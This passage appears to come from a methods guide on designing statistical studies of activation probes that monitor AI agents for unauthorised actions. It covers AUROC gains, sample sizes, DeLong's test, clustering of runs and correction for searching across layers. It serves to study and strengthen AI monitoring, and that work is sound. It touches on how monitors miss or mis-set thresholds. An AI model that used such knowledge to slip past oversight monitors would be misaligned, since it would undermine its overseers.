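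The team can also calculate the target gain from the smallest number of extra detections that would justify installing the probe. If that number is 12, the target is 0.03. If an unauthorised action could do so much damage that five would be enough, the target falls to about 0.013, and the study has to be much larger.

All of this depends on the assumption of equal spread. If the positives' scores have a standard deviation of s times the negatives', and their mean is m negative standard deviations higher, the formulas become

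AUROC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

recall at false-positive rate f = Φ((m − z) / s)

In the next table, the comparator still has equal spreads, but the probe can change the spread of the positives' scores as well as their average. The AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.83 in all three cases.

| Scores used | Detections with 490 false alarms | Detections with 98 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator alone | 65 | 26 |
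| With probe, s = 0.8 | 60 | 17 |
| With probe, s = 1 | 77 | 33 |
| With probe, s = 1.2 | 90 | 49 |

The same gain of 0.03 can therefore mean five fewer detections or 25 more at the 5% threshold. When the positives' scores are less spread out, fewer of them are very high, where the alarm threshold lies. Zhou and colleagues constructed a similar case with two normally distributed scores. The positives had a standard deviation of 2 on the first score and 1.5 on the second, while the negatives had a standard deviation of 1 on both. The first score's AUROC was 0.007 lower, but its average precision was 0.096 higher at a prevalence of 5%. By the formulas above, the first score would also detect 40% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 29% for the second.

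The equal-spread conversion is good enough for a first draft of the plan. Once exploratory data exist, the researcher should plot the comparator's scores for positives and negatives and redo the conversion with the observed spreads. If the result varies widely across plausible values of s, AUROC is a poor stand-in for detections, and recall may have to be the primary metric despite its larger standard error.

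### Four rules for judging the result

As well as a target, the plan needs a rule for deciding whether the study succeeded. It could use any of four rules, which lead to different conclusions from the same data. The table gives the chance of meeting each rule when the standard error is 0.01 and the smallest gain that matters is 0.03.

| Rule | Met if the estimate is | True gain 0 | True gain 0.015 | True gain 0.03 | True gain 0.06 |
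|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% interval lies above zero | above 0.020 | 2.5% | 32% | 85% | over 99% |
| Estimate reaches 0.03 | 0.030 or more | 0.1% | 7% | 50% | over 99% |
| 90% interval lies above 0.03 | above 0.046 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 91% |
| 90% interval lies below 0.03 | below 0.014 | 91% | 44% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The last two rules use a 90% interval because only one end matters, and this interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, recommend the same interval for one-sided tests.

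An interval above zero supports the claim that the probe adds something to this comparator, but it does not show that the gain reaches 0.03. A large enough study will meet this rule even when the gain is too small to be useful.

A plan could instead require the estimated gain to reach 0.03. A sealed study described in a later section used this kind of rule, with a bar of +0.05. If the true gain equals the bar, the estimate falls below it about half the time, and the study fails. A larger sample doesn't fix this, because it only brings the estimates closer to the bar from both sides. The rule is also too lenient in a small study. With a standard error of 0.03, a useless probe reaches the 0.03 bar 16% of the time. Meeting this rule alone shows only that the estimated gain in the sample was at least 0.03.

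An interval that lies entirely above 0.03 does support the claim that the gain is large enough to matter. Researchers call this a minimum-effect test. In the table, a true gain of 0.03 almost never passes, and the true gain has to be about 0.06 to pass reliably. To make this claim, a researcher has to calculate power for a true gain well above the minimum. Riesthuis and Cribbie found that psychologists often don't. Of the 30 power analyses they found for studies with minimum-effect tests, only seven were for that kind of test.

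When the interval lies entirely below 0.03, the researcher can claim that the probe's gain is too small to be useful. This is a one-sided version of an equivalence test, and it is the proper way to report a negative result. Failing to show a gain above zero does not justify the same claim, because the study may have been too small. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant test.

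He also describes a study that used a margin properly. An experiment with about 21 people per group had found that exposure to organic food made moral judgements much harsher. A replication with 95 and 89 people found a difference of 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The replicators had no theory of what difference would matter, so they set their margin at 0.38 points, the effect that the original experiment had a 33% chance of detecting. They could rule out effects that large. A smaller effect remained possible, but the original experiment would have had less than a 33% chance of detecting it.

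In the running example, a study with a standard error of 0.005 and an estimate of 0.012 would meet both the first and last rules, since its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.022. The researcher would conclude that the probe adds something, but too little to be useful. If the standard error is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.018, neither rule is met, and the researcher can conclude only that the study did not settle the question. The plan should include the conclusion the researcher will draw in each case.

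### A margin with stated reasons

These interval rules are only as good as the threshold that the interval must exceed. Riesthuis and Cribbie examined 60 thresholds from psychology studies that used minimum-effect tests. Researchers had set 44 of them before the study and six afterwards, and the timing of the rest was unclear. They gave no justification for 17 and based another 15 on an effect size from earlier research, which shows what others have found but not what would be useful. Riesthuis and Cribbie prefer thresholds based on a comparison of costs and benefits or a consensus among experts, and they stress that a threshold can be approximate as long as it is justified.

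Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) set a better example in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. Their audit used survey answers from 442,067 people, of whom 25,108 had had a heart attack. They tested whether a transparent model, whose workings a person can inspect, predicted heart attacks as well as nine other classifiers. Before computing any results, they fixed a margin of 0.005 AUROC and decided to call the transparent model non-inferior if the interval for the difference ruled out a shortfall that large.

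They gave three grounds for the number:

- It was smaller than any difference that could plausibly matter for this kind of screening.
- It was about a tenth of the effect that motivated the study. Earlier models had used two pieces of information that usually become available only after a diagnosis, and removing them lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05.
- It was similar in size to the variation between repeated runs with different random splits of the data, which had a standard deviation of about 0.002 to 0.003.

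The second ground is the most persuasive because it compares the margin with the effect under study. The third describes noise, but a difference smaller than the noise of a single run can still matter to a large population. The first is an assertion, though the equal-spread formulas give it some support. If the threshold still caught 85% of cases, a loss of 0.005 from the transparent model's AUROC of 0.843 would raise the share of healthy people flagged from about 35% to 36%. A health service could decide whether that increase is acceptable.

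The transparent model was non-inferior to all nine alternatives. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tested for equivalence in both directions, and eight of the nine comparisons passed on the main set of predictors. In the ninth, the transparent model was better by 0.0042 (90% interval 0.0031 to 0.0053). The estimate was inside the margin, but the upper end of the interval was just outside it, so they reported that this comparison had failed the equivalence test. They froze the margin and the rest of the protocol in version-controlled files before the full run but did not file the plan with an outside registry.

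Their 0.005 would be a poor choice for the running example. Their test set alone contained about 5,000 positive cases, and they asked whether a simpler model could replace a more complex one without a noticeable loss. For a probe, a gain of 0.005 would mean about two more detections in 10,000 runs at the 5% threshold.

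## Calculating how many positive cases are needed

A study can detect an AUROC gain of 0.03 only if the standard error of its estimate is well below 0.03. When the event is rare, that standard error depends mainly on the number of positive cases. The calculation starts with the variance of a single AUROC, which is the square of its standard error, and then extends to the difference between two AUROCs.

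### The variance of one AUROC

The usual planning formula comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*:

Var(A) = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

- A is the true AUROC.
- n₁ is the number of positive cases and n₀ the number of negatives.
- Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen positives both score higher than one randomly chosen negative. It is approximately A / (2 − A).
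- Q₂ is the probability that one randomly chosen positive scores higher than two randomly chosen negatives. It is approximately 2A² / (1 + A).

For the text comparator in the running example, A is 0.80, so Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.640. A thousand runs with 20 positives and 980 negatives give a variance of 0.0036 and a standard error of 0.060. Doubling the negatives leaves the standard error at 0.060, but doubling the positives reduces it to 0.043.

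When negatives are abundant, the terms divided by n₀ almost vanish and the formula reduces to

Var(A) ≈ (Q₂ − A²) / n₁ = 0.071 / n₁

This is the ordinary formula for the variance of an average. A positive's placement value is the share of negatives it outscores, and the AUROC is the average of these values. The constant 0.071 is the variance of the placement values, and dividing it by n₁ gives the variance of their average.

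If processing negatives takes a lot of compute, a random sample of them is enough to estimate the AUROC. With five negatives per positive, the variance of the estimate is only about 7% higher than with unlimited negatives.

The constant depends on the shape of the score distributions. The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume exponential distributions, in which the positives' scores are much more spread out than the negatives'. If both groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread, as in the first conversion in the previous section, the constant is about 0.047. The Hanley–McNeil figure is therefore higher than necessary for many studies of rare events. A researcher with exploratory data can calculate the variance of the placement values directly.

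### From one AUROC to a gain

The researcher scores the same runs with the comparator alone and with the comparator plus the probe. Write V₁ and V₂ for the variances of the two AUROC estimates and r for the correlation between them. Then

Var(gain) = V₁ + V₂ − 2r√(V₁V₂)

The correlation r describes how the two AUROCs would vary together if the researcher repeated the study many times with new runs. A sample with unusually obvious positives would raise both AUROCs, and a sample with unusually subtle ones would lower both. Subtracting one AUROC from the other removes this shared variation. If r were 1, the estimated gain would be almost the same in every sample. Testing both predictors on the same runs would not make the estimate more precise if r were 0.

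Using the variance at an AUROC of 0.80 for both predictors simplifies the formula to

Var(gain) ≈ 2 × 0.071 × (1 − r) / n₁

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors: the 1.96 needed for significance plus 0.84 so that the estimate passes 80% of the time. Setting the target effect Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for the number of positives gives

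n₁ ≈ 2.8² × 0.142 × (1 − r) / Δ² ≈ 1.12 × (1 − r) / Δ²

With r = 0.8 and Δ = 0.03, the study needs about 248 positives. At a prevalence of 2%, that takes 12,400 runs.

| Target gain | Positives, r = 0.5 | Positives, r = 0.8 | Positives, r = 0.9 | Runs at 2% prevalence, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 223 | 89 | 45 | 4,450 |
| 0.03 | 620 | 248 | 124 | 12,400 |
| 0.02 | 1,395 | 558 | 279 | 27,900 |
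| 0.01 | 5,580 | 2,230 | 1,120 | 111,500 |

Halving the target gain quadruples the number of positives needed, so a study planned around an inflated published estimate will collect too few. A researcher who took 0.075 as the target would collect only 40 positives and have about a 20% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03. With the 20 positives in the original 1,000 runs, the chance is about 12%.

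These numbers are for a test of whether the gain differs from zero. The comparison of four decision rules in the previous section assumed a standard error of 0.01. At r = 0.8, that requires about 284 positives, and a standard error of 0.005 requires about 1,140.

Both simplifications raise the estimate of how many positive cases are needed. Using the smaller variance at an AUROC of 0.83 for the second predictor lowers it from 248 to 237, and using the equal-spread constant of 0.047 for both predictors lowers it to about 165. Some runs will also crash or be impossible to label, so the researcher should divide the total number of runs by the share expected to be usable. In Gao's test on a browser agent, 173 of 192 planned runs were usable. At that rate, 12,400 usable runs would require about 13,800 attempts.

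### Which correlation to use

The correlation r is between two AUROC estimates, not between the scores that the two predictors give to individual runs. AUROC uses only the order of the scores. Replacing every comparator score with its exponential preserves that order, so the AUROC and r stay the same, but the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores changes.

When negatives are abundant, r is approximately the correlation between the positives' placement values under the two predictors. The researcher can estimate it from exploratory data by recording the share of negatives that each positive outscores under each predictor. If the correlation is 0.8, the changes in placement value from adding the probe have a standard deviation of about 0.17. Positives therefore commonly move past, or fall behind, about 17% of the negatives, whereas the study is designed to detect an average move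 of 3%.

Published tables often use the correlation between scores instead. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (Hanley and McNeil, 1983) includes a table that converts this correlation into the correlation between the areas, assuming normally distributed scores.

*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) applied that method to an AUROC increase from 0.80 to 0.82, with equal numbers of positives and negatives. Reaching 80% power required 2,807 cases per group when the correlation between scores was 0.3, 2,092 when it was 0.5, and 909 when it was 0.8. Solving the variance formula for the correlation between the AUROC estimates gives about 0.26, 0.45 and 0.76 for these three sample sizes.

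We can check the formula above against their result for the highest correlation, r = 0.76. With equal groups, the variance constant is 0.098 instead of 0.071, because a limited number of negatives adds uncertainty. This gives 921 positives, close to the published 909. With abundant negatives, the same comparison needs about 670 positives. The covariance formula printed by Emir and colleagues includes an extra factor of 2, which would make the variance negative in this example.

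Rounded scores require more data than continuous ones. When Emir and colleagues used a method for ratings in a few ordered categories, the requirement at a correlation of 0.8 rose from 909 to 1,899 per group. They also used a different variance model, so not all of the increase comes from rounding. Still, a calculation for continuous scores may not apply to a text monitor that gives marks from 1 to 5.

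The correlation also depends on the gain. It is higher when the gain is small, because a probe that adds little receives little weight and the combined score stays close to the original. Suppose the original and combined predictors both have normally distributed scores with equal spread, and the combined predictor gives the probe the best possible weight. The correlation between their scores within each outcome group is then the ratio of their separations, d. This is 1.19/1.35, or 0.88, for AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.83, and 0.96 for AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.81.

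The bottom row of the table may therefore overstate how many positives are needed. At r = 0.95, detecting a gain of 0.01 would take about 560 positives rather than 2,230. But a combination trained on a few dozen positives will have random errors in its weights, which lower the correlation. Until r has been measured in a pilot, 0.8 is a reasonable assumption for a first draft, with 0.5 as a pessimistic check.

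### DeLong's test and the paired bootstrap

After collecting the data, the researcher can estimate the standard error without assuming a shape for the distributions. DeLong's test, published in 1988, estimates it from the placement values. The test also gives each negative a placement value, equal to the share of positives that score higher than it.

The seven runs from the first section are enough to show the calculation. Adding the probe raised run B's score from 0.35 to 0.50 and changed nothing else.

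| Run | Outcome | Placement value, comparator | Placement value, with probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | positive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | positive | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | negative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| E, F and G | negative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The average change is 0.10 among the positives and also 0.10 among the negatives, because both averages describe the same incremental AUROC. The sample variance of the changes is 0.02 for the two positives and 0.05 for the five negatives. DeLong's method divides each by the number of cases in its group and adds the results:

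Var(gain) = 0.02/2 + 0.05/5 = 0.02

The standard error is 0.14, so the gain of 0.10 is 0.7 standard errors above zero. Seven runs are far too few for the test's normal approximation, but the calculation is the same for 12,400 runs.

The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by resampling. A program draws as many positives as the study had, with replacement, and does the same for the negatives. It keeps the two scores of each run together, recalculates both AUROCs and records the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. Resampling cannot add variety that is missing from the data. With the seven runs, a quarter of the resamples contain run A twice and omit run B, so they show no gain.

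*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) tested DeLong's method on simulated scores from two equally good fixed models. The samples contained 50 to 200 positives, and each setting had 20,000 repetitions. The method wrongly found a difference between the models in 4.4% to 5.4% of repetitions, depending on the setting. The simulations don't show how well the method works with only 20 positives.

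### When the same data train and test the models

The reliability of DeLong's test depends on how the scores were produced. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* reports a simulation in which the researchers fitted two logistic regressions to 500 patients, one with a new marker and one without, and compared their AUROCs on the same patients. When the marker was useless, DeLong's test was significant in fewer than 0.6% of simulations instead of the expected 5%.

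Such a strict test also misses real gains. In one setting with a useful marker, DeLong's test detected it only 10% of the time, compared with 60% for the likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better the larger regression fits the data. The paper concludes that comparing AUROCs has "vastly inferior statistical properties" and recommends testing the new marker within the regression.

Chen and colleagues dispute that conclusion and attribute the problem to how DeLong's test was used, not to AUROC. The test assumes that both models stay fixed while the test cases vary, and that their training data are independent of the test cases. The simulation broke both assumptions by refitting the models to each new set of patients and testing them on those same patients.

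Seshan, Gonen and Begg also criticised this use of the test in *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models*. They found serious bias in both the estimated difference and its variance when the predictions come from nested regressions, where one model contains all the predictors of the other plus at least one more. Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012) criticised the same practice in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*.

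Bootstrapping does not necessarily give a valid confidence interval. *Test for Incremental Value of New Biomarkers Based on OR Rules* (Wang, Huang and Luedtke, 2018) studies rules that flag a patient if either of two markers is high. It chooses the thresholds and measures the gain from adding the second marker on the same data, using a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity instead of AUROC. Because the rule can ignore the second marker, it never does worse than the first marker alone on the data used to fit it, so the estimated gain cannot be negative. When the second marker was useless, the estimates clustered at zero with a long right tail. The usual percentile bootstrap requires a symmetric distribution, so its interval was not valid in that case.

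The dispute is partly about what the researcher wants to know. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the new marker carries information that a regression with unlimited training data could use. DeLong's test, used properly, compares two particular trained models and estimates the size of the gain, which the researcher needs for a target gain of 0.03.

The likelihood-ratio test can give too many false positives in small samples. Chen and colleagues used it at the 5% level to test a useless sixteenth marker in a regression fitted to 30 positives and 60 negatives, and the false positive rate was 10%. With 480 in each group, the rate was 5.5%. The problem should be smaller for a regression on only two scores, but the rate may still exceed 5% in a study with 20 positives.

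For the running example, the solution is to train the comparator, the probe and the rule that combines them on one set of runs, freeze all three, and calculate the gain on a separate set. DeLong's test is then sound even though the models are nested. If the probe is useless, the combined predictor will usually be slightly worse than the comparator on new data, because it fitted some noise during training. This makes a false claim of a gain less likely.

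Cross-validation is useful when positives are scarce because it uses every run for both training and testing. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. The ten results are not independent, because the training sets overlap and each test set is also training data for the other nine models.

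*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 studies from leading journals that compared models this way and described their tests clearly. Of these, 204 (97%) used a test that ignored the dependence. The proportion was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared their data and code.

To measure the consequences, Zeng and colleagues made two copies of a dataset and scrambled the same share of labels in both, choosing the cases separately for each copy. Models trained on the two copies had the same expected performance, so any significant difference was a false positive. DeLong's test gave a false positive in 21% of comparisons after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and in 77% after 30 rounds. The regression simulation had the opposite error, with the test hardly ever showing a gain.

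Zeng and colleagues stress that a finding based on an invalid test can still be true, because a large difference may survive a better test. They propose splitting the data at random into two halves, cross-validating separately within each, and repeating the process with new splits. Because the two halves share no cases, researchers can estimate the dependence between rounds. But if the whole sample contains 20 positives, each half has only about 10. They also accept paired tests on one fixed split, though they warn that in a small sample the result can depend heavily on which cases land in the test set.

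A comparison between two models can remain uncertain even with a separate test set. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two language models to predict dementia and tested them on 853 people. The better version of each reached AUROCs of 0.849 and 0.839, and DeLong's test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.235. That implies a standard error of about 0.008, so the test would have 80% power only if the true difference were at least about 0.024. Each version was also the best of 252 configurations on the same 853 people, and DeLong's standard error does not account for that selection.

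### Repeated runs of one scenario

The calculations so far assume independent cases, but researchers who study agents often run one scenario many times, with the same files, instructions and permissions, and let random sampling produce different behaviour. If a probe responds to something specific to a scenario, it may rank every positive run from that scenario higher. Ten positive runs from one scenario therefore provide less evidence than ten from different scenarios.

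The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how similar cases in the same cluster are. Suppose each of m cases has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. Their total has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, so the variance of their average is

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. For ten runs with ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the ten runs provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

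If the 248 positives came from about 25 scenarios with ten positives each, they would provide only as much information as 67 independent cases. The chance of detecting a gain of 0.03 would fall from 80% to about 31%, and raising it back to 80% would take about 918 positives at ten per scenario.

For AUROC with abundant negatives, m is the number of positive runs per scenario, not the total number of runs. At a prevalence of 2%, ten runs of a scenario contain 0.2 positives on average. If the positives were spread evenly, most would be the only positive in their scenario, and clustering would barely reduce the effective sample size. But a few scenarios may produce most of the unauthorised actions, so the researcher needs to count the positives in each scenario.

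The relevant ρ is the correlation between changes in placement value. It can be much lower than the correlation between raw scores. Runs of one scenario may have nearly identical comparator scores, but if the combined predictor gives them the same scores, that similarity cancels out when the researcher subtracts one AUROC from the other. The correlation between changes can also be higher, for example when the probe raises all the positives in one scenario together and leaves those in other scenarios unchanged.

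The analysis also has to reflect the clustering, so the bootstrap should resample whole scenarios with all their runs, both positive and negative. Resampling individual runs would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. If each scenario appears in several variants with the same underlying task, resampling by task is safer. A cluster bootstrap still needs a reasonable number of clusters that contain positives. If most of the positives come from two scenarios, resampling cannot show how the probe would perform on other scenarios.

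Gao's browser-agent study followed this approach. The 173 usable runs produced 2,237 moments at which a monitor could predict task failure, but the bootstrap resampled the task templates. Adding activations to the observable information raised the AUROC by 0.0215, with a 95% interval from −0.0097 to 0.0568. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.017, so the study had 80% power only for gains of about 0.05 or more. Treating the 2,237 moments as independent would have made the estimate seem much more precise than it was.

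### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas do not cover clusters of unequal size, unusual score distributions or decision rules with several conditions. A simulation can include all of these. It generates artificial studies with a known gain and counts how often the planned analysis detects the gain.

1. Choose a design and a true gain. A first attempt might have 1,240 scenarios with ten runs each, a prevalence of 2% and AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.83.
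2. Give each scenario its own probability of an unauthorised action, averaging 2%, and draw the outcome of each run. The probabilities should vary enough to concentrate the positives about as much as in the exploratory data.
3. Draw two scores for each run, one from the comparator and one from the comparator plus the probe. For negatives, both average zero. For positives, they average 1.19 and 1.35. Every score has a standard deviation of 1, and the two scores of a run have a chosen correlation, such as 0.88.
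4. Build each score from a part shared by the whole scenario and a part specific to the run. For ρ = 0.3, the shared part has a variance of 0.3 and the specific part 0.7. Choose the correlation between the two predictors' shared parts as well, because it determines how far the runs in a scenario move together when the probe is added.
5. Apply the complete planned analysis, including exclusions, the cluster bootstrap and the rule for success.
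6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 2,000 times. The share of successes is the power, with a standard error of about one percentage point.
7. Set the positives' average to 1.19 for both scores and repeat. There is now no gain, so a two-sided 5% test should wrongly report an improvement about 2.5% of the time. If it does so much more often, the analysis needs repair.
8. Change the number of scenarios until the power reaches 80%. Repeat this with a lower prevalence, a lower correlation between predictors and stronger clustering, and plan for a combination that is unfavourable but plausible.

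Chen and colleagues used a simpler version of this two-score model to test DeLong's method. Because the model assumes equal spreads, a simulation without clustering will need fewer positives than the 248 from the Hanley–McNeil formula. When enough real scores exist, the researcher can replace steps 2 to 4 by adjusting the scores in the exploratory data so that the gain equals the target, then resampling scenarios from that data.

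The recipe assumes the predictors are already trained. If the researcher will train them after fixing the plan, each repetition should also generate training data and fit the predictors before testing them. The appendix to *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* describes a procedure that refits both regressions in each repetition, but it tests them on their own training data. For the planned study, each repetition needs a separate set of test cases.

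### How many negatives a threshold needs

Measuring recall at a fixed false-positive rate also requires enough negatives to set the threshold. Suppose the researcher wants 95% confidence that the monitor will flag no more than 5% of future negatives. The strictest threshold the researcher can set from a sample is the highest score among its negatives, with the monitor flagging anything above it.

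That threshold is too low if every negative in the sample happens to fall outside the top 5% of the negative population. For m independent negatives, the probability is 0.95^m. It has to be no more than 5%:

0.95^m ≤ 0.05

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

The researcher therefore needs at least 59 independent negatives. For a 10% false-positive rate, replacing 0.95 with 0.90 on the left gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 negatives. For the 1% rate in the running example, the minimum is 299.

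In the browser-agent study, Gao had only 23 independent negatives for calibration, too few even for the 10% rate. The plan required the monitor to abstain in that case, so it raised no alarms. Gao declined to report the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success, since any monitor that never raises an alarm has that rate.

These are minimums for setting any threshold at all, and a study that only just meets them will have lower recall. With 59 negatives, the threshold has to be the highest of their scores, which on average only 1.7% of future negatives will exceed. That is about a third of the 5% limit, so the monitor misses positives that a lower threshold would catch. In a setting with 372 negatives, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score for the same limit, which on average about 3.2% of future negatives will exceed.

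The negatives must be independent, and they should be whole runs if false alarms are counted per run. If a harmless run contains ten commands and each has a separate 5% chance of setting off the monitor, the run has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A researcher who keeps the highest score in each run, as suggested for the running example, should use those scores to set the threshold. Repeated runs of one scenario do not count as separate negatives either.

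The calculation also assumes that future negatives resemble the ones in the sample. In Gao's prompt-injection test, 100 negatives were enough to set a threshold that capped the estimated false-positive rate at 8.9%. On the test set, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If both sets had come from the same population, the probability of a result that bad would have been about 0.002.

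A study with enough negatives also needs enough positives. Under the equal-spread conversion, a gain of 0.03 in AUROC should raise recall by about six percentage points at a 5% false-positive rate. Suppose that, of all positives, the probe helps to catch 10% that the comparator missed but loses 4% that the comparator caught. A paired test then needs about 300 positives for 80% power, even if the thresholds are known exactly. If the probe instead helps to catch 6% and loses none, the net gain is the same but about 125 positives are enough. The power calculation for recall therefore needs separate estimates of the new and lost detections, not just their difference.

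## Choosing slices, layers and token positions in advance

The requirement of 248 positive cases applies to a single analysis. Suppose instead that the researcher reads the probe at five token positions in each of the 32 layers of the agent's model and reports only the largest gain. That makes 160 combinations of layer and position, and the error rates in the plan no longer hold.

### How a search produces gains

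With 248 positives, each estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.011. If the probe adds nothing in any cell and the 160 estimates vary independently, the largest averages 2.67 standard errors above zero, or about 0.029. The largest gain from a search through useless probes is therefore, on average, almost exactly the gain the researchers hope to find. The chance that at least one cell shows a significant gain is 98%. With only 20 positives, the largest gain averages 0.10.

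Estimates from neighbouring layers do not vary independently. Each layer adds an update to the activations that it receives, so layers 22 and 23 hold much of the same information, and their probes tend to misrank the same runs. If every pair of estimated gains has correlation c, then

expected largest gain ≈ 2.67 × standard error × √(1 − c)

At c = 0.8, the expected largest gain falls from 0.029 to 0.013. But the chance that at least one cell shows a significant gain is still about 20%, eight times the intended 2.5%.

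Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured how much choosing the best layer can inflate a result. The study searched a small model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using 45 pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and kept the best of 29 layers. When Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs, the best layer still had an average AUROC of 0.588, and it exceeded 0.664 in 5% of shuffles. The real labels gave 0.938, which selection could not explain. Selection would be harder to rule out for a gain of 0.03 over a strong comparator.

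Token positions raise the same problem. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compared a probe with a baseline of behavioural statistics at nine points in a model's reasoning, using 200 cases. The probe's lead averaged 0.035 but was 0.074 at the most favourable point. The paper gives both numbers, but if it had given only the larger one, readers would have seen a lead about twice the average.

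### What each remedy costs

The table compares five ways to deal with the 160 cells, assuming a true gain of 0.03 in the cell that matters.

| Remedy | Positives needed for 80% power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One primary analysis | 248 | Cannot claim a gain in any other cell |
| Bonferroni correction | 625 | Ignores correlation between cells |
| Permutation of the maximum | About 460 if c = 0.8, 625 if cells are independent | Takes more computation and care |
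| Testing in a fixed order | 248 for the first test | Stops at the first failure |
| Selection on exploratory data | 248, plus those used to explore | May select a poor cell |

The plan names one primary analysis, defined by a single outcome, slice, layer, position, comparator and metric, and the main claim depends on that analysis alone. The researcher can still report the other 159 cells as exploratory. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, uses a single pre-registered number and so needs no correction across layers. For audits of several models or benchmarks, it recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. This procedure suits a survey of many models better than a study with one main claim.

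A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With 160 tests, each has a threshold of 0.031%, so an estimate must be at least 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The study then needs 625 positives instead of 248, or about 31,000 runs instead of 12,400. With only 248 positives, the correction lowers power from 80% to 21%. Shortening the list helps much only if the cut is drastic, since 80 tests still require about 574 positives and five require 369.

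**Permutation of the maximum.** This method measures how large the best gain tends to be when the probe adds nothing, using the study's own data. Vicidomini could simply shuffle the labels because the study had no comparator. In the running example, that would also destroy the comparator's ability to predict the outcome, so the researcher has to shuffle the activations instead:

1. Sort the runs by comparator score and divide them into narrow bands.
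2. Within each band, exchange activations between runs at random. All 160 readings from a run move together, while outcomes and comparator scores stay where they are.
3. Repeat the whole analysis in all 160 cells and record the largest gain.
4. Do this 999 times.
5. Count the shuffles whose largest gain equals or exceeds the real one, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

Shuffling keeps the readings from each run together, so the shuffled data preserve the correlation between layers. If c is 0.8, the largest gain must exceed about 3.0 standard errors rather than 3.6, so fewer positives are enough. The p-value is approximate because comparator scores still differ a little within a band.

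If the probes were trained on separate data, the researcher only has to recalculate some AUROCs for each shuffle. Otherwise, the researcher has to train 160 new probes for each shuffle. *Excess Separability* reduces the computation by using ridge regression, whose predictions, unlike those of logistic regression, are a linear function of the labels. It estimates that 1,000 label shuffles across 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

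The shuffled analyses have to repeat every choice the researcher made. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), for example, identified four attention heads, which are components within a layer, that mattered for a task. All four ranked in the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of copying. Shuffled scores matched that result with probability 0.0013, but the probability rose to 0.0133 when each shuffle could also use the best of three measures and the best of three cutoffs.

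Labels of related cases also have to be swapped together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) applies the same label swap to all duplicates of a case, and its test requires at least eight independent groups in both the selection data and the evaluation data.

In fixed-order testing, the plan lists the analyses by importance. The researcher tests the first at the full 5% level, moves to the next only if it succeeds, and stops at the first failure. This keeps the chance of any false claim at 5% without a correction for multiple tests. The order has to be right because one failure rules out a claim about everything below it. If two tests each have 80% power and their errors are independent, both succeed only 64% of the time.

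To select on exploratory data, the researcher searches all 160 cells on one set of runs and tests only the best one on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose from 32 layers the one with the highest cross-validated AUROC on its training data. Its rule of taking the earliest such layer settles ties in advance.

This method prevents a false claim but does not guarantee a good choice. Suppose only one of 160 cells has a true gain, of 0.03, and the exploratory data contain 60 positives. If the estimates are independent, the researcher selects the right cell only about 12% of the time. The exploratory data may also differ from the data that matter. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that the standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 for two lie-detection probes, which were weak or near chance on most evaluations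 at those layers. The paper used layers 22 and 36, chosen by other means, for its main results and reported the early layers as controls.

A leaky split can make the selection meaningless. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used data in which each example had a near-copy with the opposite label. When a random split separated these pairs, a probe at layer 8 had an accuracy of 0.24 on the held-out half. Keeping the pairs together raised the accuracy to 0.56.

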